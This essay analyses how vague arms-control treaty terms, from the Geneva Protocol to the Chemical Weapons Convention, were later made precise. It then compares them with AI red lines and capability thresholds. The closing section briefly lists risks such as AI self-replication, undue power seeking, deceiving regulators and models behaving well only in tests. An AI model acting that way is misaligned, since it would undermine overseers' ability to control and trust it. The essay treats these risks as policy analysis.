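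The United States was still not a party. It had signed in 1925, but the army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against ratification, and the treaty's supporters withdrew it from the Senate floor in 1926. President Nixon resubmitted it in August 1970 with an understanding that it did not cover riot-control agents or herbicides. Leading senators would not approve it on those terms, and it stalled for four more years.

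President Ford reached a compromise. His administration kept its legal interpretation of the Protocol but renounced, as a matter of policy, most of the uses that had caused the dispute. The Senate then gave its consent, and the United States became a party in April 1975, with a reservation allowing it to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones. In Executive Order 11850, signed on 8 April, Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation on American bases and around their immediate defensive perimeters. He also renounced the first use of riot-control agents except "in defensive military modes to save lives". The order's examples included rioting prisoners of war, attackers who used civilians as a screen, and the rescue of downed aircrews. The president had to approve any use in advance.

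The order restricted conduct more precisely than the Protocol did, but it was a national policy that a later president could change, and it gave other states no right to enforce it. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020) notes that the United States still sees military roles for irritants.

### Four tests in war

Disputes about tear gas tested the edge of the ban. In three wars, armies used weapons that fell well inside it.

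| Conflict | Attacker's legal position | Victim's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Party since 1928, no reservation | Party since 1935 |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Signed but did not ratify | Party since 1929 |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Party since 1931, with a reservation | Party since 1929 |

Ethiopia joined the Protocol in September 1935, shortly before Italy invaded. From December, Italian aircraft attacked soldiers and civilians with mustard gas. The Protocol's wording clearly covered these attacks. Even if Italy had reserved a right to retaliate in kind, it would not have applied, because Ethiopia had not used gas. Italian officials tried to justify the gas as a reprisal for other crimes, such as the killing of a captured airman, but the Protocol contains no exception for such reprisals.

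The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it left out oil and lifted the sanctions in July 1936. Britain and France did not want to drive Italy towards Germany. A penalty clause in the Protocol would probably have changed little, because the League's members could already impose sanctions and chose weak ones. Italy therefore escaped punishment for using gas mainly because they lacked the will to punish it. Italy's delegate in 1925, General de Marinis, had argued that banning the use of gas mattered far more than banning its trade.

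Japan, by contrast, had not ratified the Protocol, so the treaty did not bind it when its forces used poison gas and spread disease in China. After the war, prosecutors in Tokyo relied on older treaties instead of the Protocol to accuse Japanese leaders of using gas, but the judgment did not address the charge. The legal case was weak because Japan had not ratified the Protocol, but this does not explain why Japan used gas against the Chinese and avoided using it against American troops. China had little ability to respond in kind, while President Roosevelt had threatened "full and swift retaliation". In Japanese records from 1944, the reasons given for a decision against using gas include a legal obligation, Japan's small stockpile and the exposure of its home islands.

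The main armies in Europe did not use gas against one another in the Second World War, although Germany used it to murder millions of people in its camps. Both sides had promised to observe the Protocol. Major Frederic Brown, whose history of chemical warfare Bunn relies on, concludes that fear of German retaliation was Britain's main restraint, though Britain apparently considered using gas first if nothing else could stop an invasion. Brown attributes Germany's restraint to fear of retaliation, leading officials' dislike of gas, and a lack of preparation that came partly from that dislike and partly from the Versailles ban on making gas.

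A calculation with invented numbers shows how these restraints could work together. Suppose an army gains 10 by using gas first and loses 30 if its enemy replies in kind. It should refrain if it thinks the chance of retaliation is greater than one in three. If it also loses 4 by breaking the ban, through lost allies and reluctant officers, it should refrain at any chance above one in five. But against an enemy that has no gas, the army still gains 6, so the loss of 4 is too small to deter it. Italy faced such an enemy in Ethiopia, and Japan faced nearly the same situation in China.

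On this account, the absence of a ban on stockpiles helped keep the peace between well-armed enemies. States that had reserved the right to retaliate could lawfully threaten to do so, and their stockpiles made the threat believable. The arrangement gave poorer countries almost no protection, as non-producing states had feared when they opposed the export ban.

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and added nerve agents the following year. Iraq had reserved the right to retaliate, but there was no good evidence that Iran had used gas first, so the reservation did not excuse the attacks. UN investigators confirmed the attacks in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq until 1986, and it imposed no sanctions. The United States and several other governments were more worried about an Iranian victory than about Iraq's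 use of chemical weapons.

Iraq also bought equipment and ingredients for its chemical weapons from foreign companies. The Protocol did not cover production, so it prohibited neither the sales nor the factories. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja with gas, killing thousands of civilians in the Iraqi Kurdish town, which Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken. Iraq used gas against its Kurdish population again after the ceasefire with Iran that August. The parties to the Protocol had made promises only to each other, so these later attacks fell outside its terms. On 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire, the Security Council promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons in future.

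### Did the loose text help the norm to grow?

Defenders of the Protocol can point to how much its ban came to cover. It covered nerve agents, which Germany developed in the 1930s, without needing an amendment. The 1969 resolution condemned the weapons "regardless of any technical developments", as the Case Matrix Network records. In 1987 the Protocol became the legal basis for a standing UN procedure to investigate alleged attacks. Zanders adds that the founders of the International Criminal Court reused its language in 1998 to define a war crime, which attached a penalty to that language for the first time.

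The ban also spread to states outside the Protocol. Before 1966, scholars disagreed about whether customary law prohibited gas, partly because the United States, the strongest military power, had not ratified the Protocol. In December 1966 the General Assembly called on all states to observe its "principles and objectives", by 91 votes to none with four abstentions. The United States and Japan voted in favor. Bunn takes these votes as strong evidence of a customary rule against first use. France, though a party, objected that states that had never accepted the treaty could hardly be required to comply with it. Most governments and lawyers now hold that the rule binds all states, which would close the gap for non-parties.

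But the ban's breadth explains this growth better than its vagueness does. Nerve agents are poisonous on any reading, so the drafters covered them by naming a wide category, much as a rule against "vehicles" covers a new kind of car. The wording was unclear about tear gas and herbicides, and governments argued for decades over whether the ban covered them. Two governments changed sides when their military needs or policing methods changed.

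It is also hard to show how much the norm itself restrained anyone. Perhaps the best evidence comes from the Pacific in 1945, when American planners considered using gas against Japanese troops who could no longer retaliate effectively. The joint chiefs never recommended it to the president, and Bunn thinks distaste for gas among military men probably played a major role. The war ended before an invasion of Japan's main islands could test that restraint. The norm was weaker in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. Egypt had been a party to the Protocol since 1928, but Yemen had not joined, and Egypt's use of poison gas there met little international response.

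The less favorable judgement is that the Protocol left arsenals intact and attackers unpunished. The first criticism is plainly right, since the huge American and Russian stockpiles described earlier did not violate the Protocol. Writing for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco credits the stronger taboo to the later Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession and provides for inspections. The second is less convincing as a criticism of the text, because Italy and Iraq broke a clear rule and other states had enough evidence to act if they had wanted to.

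A treaty with inspections and a ban on production might have made Iraq's program harder to build, but states probably would not have accepted one in 1925. Military advisers at the League and the Washington conference of 1922 had insisted that governments could not control peacetime chemistry. The US Senate was unwilling to accept even the Protocol's short promise, and Japan did not ratify it until 1970.

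## How vague treaty terms are made precise later

Governments argued for decades about whether the Geneva Protocol banned tear gas, partly because the protocol gave nobody the authority to decide. Negotiators of later treaties could provide for such disputes in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides and who can block a decision.

### Who decides and who can block

| Tool | Who decides | Who can block |
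|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement or later practice | The parties | Any party |
| Review conference | The parties that attend | Usually any of them |
| Standing commission of two parties | Both governments | Either government |
| Annex with a simplified amendment procedure (Chemical Weapons Convention) | A council, or all members if one objects | More than a third of the members voting |
| Court | Judges | A state that has not accepted the court's jurisdiction |

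Parties can clarify a treaty's terms in an agreed statement, either when they sign the treaty, as with Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty, or years later. Consistent later practice can have the same legal effect if it shows that all the parties accept a particular reading. The UN General Assembly's 1969 vote on chemical agents did not show such agreement because the vote was divided.

A review conference can fill a gap in a treaty when no government wants to defend the gap. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making and keeping germ weapons but does not mention using them. At the 1996 review conference, its parties declared by consensus that any use would violate the convention. Consensus is much harder to reach on a contested point. Even if each of 193 governments had just a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none would object is about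 14 percent.

Treaties between two states often set up a standing commission. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the commission for the START I nuclear treaty. Diplomats, military officers and technical experts from both sides met several times a year, in confidence, and decided by consensus. Such a commission can clarify a treaty's terms while both governments want the treaty to last. In 1978, the ABM Treaty's commission agreed on what it meant to test a missile or radar "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define. But either government can stop the work by refusing to meet. The United States reported in January 2023 that Russia had not met for a session of the New START commission since October 2021.

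Drafters can also put technical details in an annex and make the annex easier to change than the main text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the main text, but Article XV sets out a quicker procedure for changing the lists of chemicals. The Executive Council, which has 41 elected members, recommends that the parties adopt or reject a proposal, and the recommendation takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the question goes to the annual conference of all members, which tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

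A court can decide a question even if the losing party objects. The whaling convention of 1946 lets governments permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", a term it does not define. Japan relied on this exception for a whaling program in the Antarctic, and Australia sued. In 2014 the International Court of Justice considered whether the program's design was reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to define scientific research in general. The judges noted that Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. They ruled by twelve votes to four that the program did not fall within the exception. The next year Japan excluded disputes about marine life from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, much as Britain did for nuclear disarmament after the Marshall Islands case. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019.

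### A general ban with three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, combines a broad ban with precise lists. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as quoted in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

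The types and quantities of chemicals a state keeps must also be consistent with a permitted purpose. If a government says it keeps the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, a few grams would fit that explanation, but ten tons would not. Inspectors can therefore check the stated purpose against what is in the store without having to know what officials intend.

The convention's three lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit routinely, but the ban is not limited to the chemicals on them. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients. A state may hold no more than one ton of them in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War and that factories now use to make plastics. Companies may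 produce it in bulk, but governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tons a year.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) applies both the lists and the general criterion. Its inspectors check declared sites, and its experts can investigate the use of any toxic chemical. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for clarification under Article IX or request a challenge inspection, which Wasil and colleagues say the accused state cannot refuse. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

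### Chlorine, which is on no schedule

Chlorine is not on any of the three schedules, and waterworks all over the world use it to disinfect drinking water. When Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014, it could lawfully keep chlorine for this purpose. A container of chlorine became a chemical weapon once soldiers prepared to drop it on people.

In 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that attackers had repeatedly used chlorine against villages in northern Syria, but it had no authority to identify the attackers. A joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations did that until November 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In January 2023 its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter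 had dropped the chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018.

No one had to amend the convention to reach this finding, because the general purpose criterion already covered chlorine. But possessing chlorine proves very little, so investigators need evidence of what someone did with it. In a current example, former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses to suspected attacks in Sudan, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). Two described barrel-like objects near a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili refinery in September 2024, and said around 20 workers developed breathing problems. The former officials found the accounts credible, but did not identify the chemical or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon. Sudan denies using chemical weapons.

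Members of the OPCW have asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX. In November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said that nobody had yet given her staff detailed information, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations*.

### Adding Novichok to the lists

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The general purpose criterion already banned using the poison as a weapon, but no schedule listed it.

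Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces how member states added these agents to the treaty's lists. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered them in 2011, but published descriptions of their structure conflicted and the advisers could not verify any. After the Salisbury attack, OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the attack might call for a change to the lists, and Russia wanted the director-general to draft one. But only a member state can make a formal proposal, and none had done so when the same chemical killed a woman in the nearby town of Amesbury. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted the first proposal on 16 October.

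Russia submitted a rival package of five additions in November. The Executive Council accepted the first proposal by consensus in January 2019, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five items did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On the same day in April, Russia objected to the acceptance and Burundi to the rejection, so both proposals went to the full conference.

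Russia then revised its package, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia dropped its opposition after other members accepted its alternative. The voting rule probably encouraged this compromise, because Russia could delay the Western proposal by objecting but could not veto it. Without a deal, Russia risked losing votes on both proposals.

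The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019), 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Governments then had to declare any facility that worked with the listed agents and open it to inspection. About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories found a related nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule itself. Kelle sees this as a limit of any list-based approach, and recommended that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference. The criterion still applies, but the conference ended without an agreed final document, and members missed an opportunity to clarify it.

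### Riot-control agents and the "method of warfare"

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of riot-control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare", while Article II allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". These rules clearly allow police to disperse a crowd at home with tear gas and forbid an army to drive enemy soldiers out of trenches with it. But soldiers also control prisoners of war, rescue downed pilots and patrol occupied cities, and the convention does not define either phrase precisely enough to settle whether they may use tear gas for these tasks.

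When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to preserve President Ford's 1975 order, which permits some defensive uses of these agents in war. Several other governments read the ban more strictly. Members could adopt a common reading by a two-thirds vote, but they have not. The United States has little reason to propose a definition that might remove its exceptions, and other governments may prefer to keep some discretion for their own forces.

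### Drugs that act on the brain

The law-enforcement exception was also ambiguous. It could be read as allowing police to use only riot-control agents, whose effects wear off quickly, or any toxic chemical of a suitable type and quantity. This became a practical question in October 2002, when Chechen militants took hundreds of hostages in a Moscow theater. Before storming the building, Russian forces pumped in an aerosol containing drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful anesthetic. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the drugs.

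Members narrowed the exception on 1 December 2021 through an OPCW decision that treats the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system as "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". They relied on a finding by the organization's scientific advisers that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin in aerosol form, because they spread unevenly, people react to them differently, and police need them to work fast. A dose that quickly sedates one person may stop another from breathing. The decision does not affect medical use, and members asked the advisers to keep reviewing the evidence.

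The vote was 85 to 10, according to a US government report that Iran Watch reproduces. The Russian envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the state news agency TASS that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, and that about 10,000 such substances were used in farming, medicine and other fields. But the decision restricts only one way of delivering the chemicals for one purpose, which weakens his objection, because a hospital or farm needs no list to know that it may keep using them. Police might still argue about whether the decision covers a chemical that both irritates the eyes and sedates.

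When an interpretation is adopted by majority vote, it is unclear whether the losing side must accept it. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten states that opposed the 2021 decision may not feel constrained by it. In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement among the parties about their treaty's meaning. The Chemical Weapons Convention authorizes its conference to take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope, which makes the 2021 decision more authoritative than a General Assembly resolution. But members can take a dispute to the Court only by mutual consent, so a definitive ruling is unlikely.

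### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of dropping grenades of CS tear gas from drones to force soldiers out of cover so that other weapons can hit them. In May 2024 the OPCW said that the two countries' accusations against each other were "insufficiently substantiated". That November it confirmed CS for the first time, in samples from a Ukrainian trench (the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*). It confirmed CS in further samples in February and June 2025. The June samples came from two grenade shells, soil, plants and the remains of a drone, and the OPCW's report did not blame either side (The Sun's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*).

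In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation attributed a September 2024 tear gas attack to Russian forces. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, calls the investigation the first to connect the gas to the Russian military. Investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the gas grenade falling. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* adds that they traced such grenades to a Russian state manufacturer. The OPCW provided expert help, which its members had authorized in 2018 for any state investigating an attack on its own territory. But Ukraine, not the OPCW, made the attribution and the claim that more than 14,000 similar incidents have occurred since 2022.

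Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of riot-control agents in the war and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible (Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). The day before, Russia had failed for the fourth year in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*).

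The vagueness of "method of warfare" has mattered little in this dispute, because any reasonable reading of the phrase covers gassing soldiers in a trench. In Vietnam, the United States defended its use of tear gas as lawful. Russia has instead denied Ukraine's allegations, which suggests that the 1993 wording made a legal defense harder. If the allegations are true, though, the wording did not stop the attacks.

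### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar general purpose criterion. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This criterion covers newly engineered microbes without an amendment, but the convention has no schedules and no inspectorate.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not properly check this explanation until 1992. The convention let states complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The program's scale became known mainly through defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir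 Pasechnik in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. It violated Article I on any reading, so clearer wording would not have helped much without inspections.

Some defensive research is harder to classify. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how well it worked. American officials considered this lawful because its purpose was protective, but the Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes. No organization had the authority to inspect the project or decide whether the bomblet was protective research or a banned weapon.

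Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have introduced declarations and inspections. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection partly to fear that inspectors would expose companies' proprietary information. Members agreed to new talks only in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group. The group's mandate includes compliance and verification, and according to the United Nations, the group may consider "possible legally-binding measures".

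By August 2026 the group had not agreed on its recommendations. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes "modest progress" in February and a new draft decision from the chair. In August, delegates revised a draft report several times but formally adopted only a brief procedural report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The group's deadline is December 2026, and the United Nations' *Session Program* lists its tenth session for 7 to 11 December. Even if the group agrees on recommendations by then, governments would still have to negotiate and ratify any binding inspection system.

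### When later precision arrives

Three conditions seem to help parties make a vague treaty more precise: a body with authority to decide, a voting rule that does not require unanimity, and a shocking event.

| Question | Votes needed | Earlier event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the biological convention ban use? | Consensus | None | Agreed in 1996 |
| How should anyone verify the biological convention? | Consensus | Exposure of the Soviet program | No inspection system |
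| May the OPCW name attackers in Syria? | Two-thirds | Attacks in Syria, Salisbury | Approved in 2018 |
| Should Schedule 1 include Novichoks? | Two-thirds if a party objects | Salisbury | Agreed in 2019 |
| May police use aerosolised sedatives? | Two-thirds | Moscow theater siege | Ruled out in 2021 |
| What is a "method of warfare"? | Two-thirds | Tear gas attacks in Ukraine | No definition |

The voting rule matters most when some governments object. The decisions of 2018 and 2021 would both have failed under a consensus rule, whereas in 1996 nobody wanted to defend the use of germ weapons. A two-thirds rule does not help if members do not call a vote, as with the term "method of warfare".

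Shocking events mainly get governments to act on problems that experts already know about. The OPCW's advisers discussed Novichoks seven years before the Salisbury attack, but the chemical lists did not change. After the attack, members agreed on a change within 21 months. But the decision on aerosolised drugs came 19 years after the Moscow siege, and the exposure of the Soviet biological weapons program has still not led to inspections. Shocks therefore seem to work best when a body that can act on them already exists.

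Six cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes. The two conventions also differ in more than their voting rules. A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so an inspectorate might have had less success there even with the OPCW's powers.

A body's authority also depends on money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because of unpaid American contributions. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December, and the interruption could delay destroying weapons that inspectors had recently found in Syria. A large contributor can leave the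 organization unable to carry out its members' decisions, even though no single member can veto a vote of the OPCW's conference.

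## How precise today's AI capability thresholds are

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can vote on what an unclear term covers, and its inspectors can collect samples. No organization has comparable powers over AI capabilities. Scientists, campaigners, companies and legislators have written thresholds for advanced AI in the past three years, but the company a threshold restricts usually decides whether its own models have crossed it.

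### The Beijing statement of 2024

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and proposed five red lines for AI. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024) is not binding, but later proposals have borrowed from it.

| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Wording that needs judgement |
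|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | Copy or improve itself without people's consent and help | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence too far | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Help people to design weapons of mass destruction | "substantially increase" |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out damaging attacks autonomously | "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
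| Deception | Mislead designers or regulators about the other four | "consistently" |

"Unduly" is the least precise of these terms. An AI agent that rents extra computing power to finish a job has slightly increased its power. Whether the increase is undue depends on what its user authorized, how much it rented and what else it could do with the extra capacity. The scientists still needed a qualifier, because a ban on every gain in influence would cover an agent that finds a new customer for a shop.

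"Substantially" concerns a quantity, so later drafters could replace it with a number. If 10 out of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task without an AI system and 15 out of 100 complete it with one, the system has raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, or by half. The statement doesn't make clear whether that increase is substantial. It also lacks a baseline, and a system that helps a great deal compared with a library may hardly help compared with a search engine.

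Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This definition and the 2021 baseline make the comparison fairly clear, but someone still has to decide how much assistance is meaningful.

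### What counts as human approval

"Explicit human approval" seems more definite because it rules out assumed permission, but it does not specify who must approve, how much one approval covers, or what the approver must understand. An engineer could approve a year of automated research in a single sentence, or approve 1,000 separate changes a day while spending less than 30 seconds on each. In both cases the approval would be explicit, but the engineer would have little control.

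*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) says that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The paper also shows how easily restating the rule can change it. One passage says that no AI system should be "able" to improve itself without approval, as in the Beijing text, while another says that no system should be "allowed" to. To meet the first version, a company must build barriers that its system cannot get past. It could meet the second with a written policy, even if the system were capable of ignoring it.

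The words "and assistance" may be stricter than "approval". Taken literally, they rule out fully automated AI research even if a company's board approves every step, because no person would be helping.

Clymer and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They did not define approval, but recommended that developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, and be able to detect AI agents misusing computing power. An approval means more if the person giving it knows these things.

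They also propose two thresholds. One is met when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" at a company, meaning that the company would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This defines "most" by comparing two productivity losses, but the company would have to estimate both, because no company will lay off half of those employees to measure one of them.

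The second threshold covers agents that can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. "Rapidly" means within about a year, and "catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time, a higher limit than most readers would expect. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

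### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, has a "Critical" threshold above High for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach Critical for self-improvement by meeting either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which the framework does not define further. The "lagging indicator" is that the model causes a "generational model improvement" in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The framework's example is an improvement like that from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, made in four weeks.

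One-fifth is an exact fraction of an uncertain quantity. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model that December. It announced o3 later in December and released it in April 2025. The choice of dates more than doubles the time limit:

| Start | End | Time taken (weeks) | One-fifth (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview of o1 | Announcement of o3 | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| Full release of o1 | Release of o3 | 18.9 | 3.8 |
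| Preview of o1 | Release of o3 | 30.9 | 6.2 |

The length of "several months" matters even more. At five times the pace of 2024, a model will have produced 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before it crosses the line if "several" means three, and 30 months' worth if it means six. By comparison, lowering the required speed-up from five times to four would reduce the three-month total only from 15 to 12.

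*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique published online, estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's indicator, a fivefold speed-up, triggers a halt. It notes that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used a twofold speed-up, and objects that OpenAI certifies itself. In the safety report for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators.

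The complaint about delay applies only to the lagging indicator. A superhuman research agent would cross the Critical threshold at once, giving an earlier warning. But OpenAI would first have to recognise the agent as superhuman, which is a vaguer test than the lagging indicator.

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance for each automated test, a score which suggests that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. But the final decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. This discretion is useful because test scores can be misleading. A model may have seen the answers during training, or the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability. But discretion also lets a company discount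 a score that it would prefer to ignore.

### A call for red lines that names none

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines". It mentions risks such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment but proposes no red lines. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. In their FAQ, the organizers give examples of red lines, such as a ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons, but say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line and that "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" will have to supply the definitions.

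Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and was a lead organizer of the call, has said that it left out specific red lines because they would have reduced the number of signatures and because the team was unsure which lines were best. He also thinks a treaty need not contain the technical details, because an expert body could work them out and update them as the science develops.

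Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that people who signed such a broad call may have agreed to different things, which could cause confusion and conflict later. One signatory may want to stop the development of superintelligence, while another only wants to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. The call imposes no duties, so neither loses anything by signing. Problems would arise if campaigners cited all 300 names in support of a particular red line.

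Segerie says an arbitrary line is better than none, though he accepts that the call can look vague and that AI development may offer no natural place for a line. He argues that a limit such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year is useful in nuclear power and aviation, even though regulators could have set it ten times higher or lower. But AI developers would struggle to apply such a limit wherever regulators set it. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from its parts and from past accidents, while AI developers have no comparably tested way to estimate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe.

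His plan for a technical body has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can update its lists of chemicals without amending the main text. But the drafters put the ban itself in the main text. An expert body with no agreed ban to apply would have to make the political choice of what to ban as well as the technical one.

The campaign aims for a finished agreement by the end of 2026, but under their published plan, its organizers would settle for a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. Governments had not reached an agreement by early October 2026, and at the end of November OpenAI was still proposing common limits for the industry to adopt.

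The organizers say diplomats from more than twenty countries have taken part in the initiative. Six workshops in five countries all identified the same areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is some progress, but it doesn't settle where to draw the red lines within each area.

### Hurdles that experts identified

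Seventy-six experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines on 4 December 2025, in a closed London session of the annual Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes their ideas, not all of which had full support.

The participants' first hurdle for AI that improves itself was "Arbitrary Thresholds". Developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, and their reliance on this help can grow gradually. Any limit will be contentious because a system just above it will differ little from one just below it.

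A limit can work even if it is arbitrary, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was. That limit could work because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a unit and could measure yields, though imperfectly. AI developers have not agreed on a unit for self-improvement.

Some participants avoided the problem by proposing to ban a technique instead of a degree of progress. Under this proposal, no AI system could update its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in real time. Engineers can tell fairly clearly whether a system does this. But a company could comply while its AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and generated the data for the next model, so the ban would miss much of the self-improvement that worried the participants. Another recommendation was for "safety-case triggers or thresholds (yet to be defined)" that would automatically bring in stricter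 rules, but defining them is the hardest part.

The other hurdles affect different steps of enforcement:

| Hurdle | Main step affected |
|---|---|
| A model may behave well in tests and pursue other goals elsewhere | Observing |
| A person may approve an AI system's decisions without reviewing them | Observing |
| Experts dispute what counts as "material" manipulation | Classifying |
| Any limit on gradual self-improvement is arbitrary | Classifying |
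| The United States and China compete over advanced AI | Agreeing |
| Governments and companies may claim national security exemptions | Responding |

Better wording would help mainly with the two classification hurdles. The participants raised the problem of unreviewed approvals when discussing weapons, but it applies equally to the Beijing statement's "explicit human approval". An inspector may be able to confirm that someone approved an action, but not that they considered it first.

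Participants also recommended that regulators hold AI companies to the limits in their existing policies. In 2026, OpenAI's models became a test case for one of those limits.

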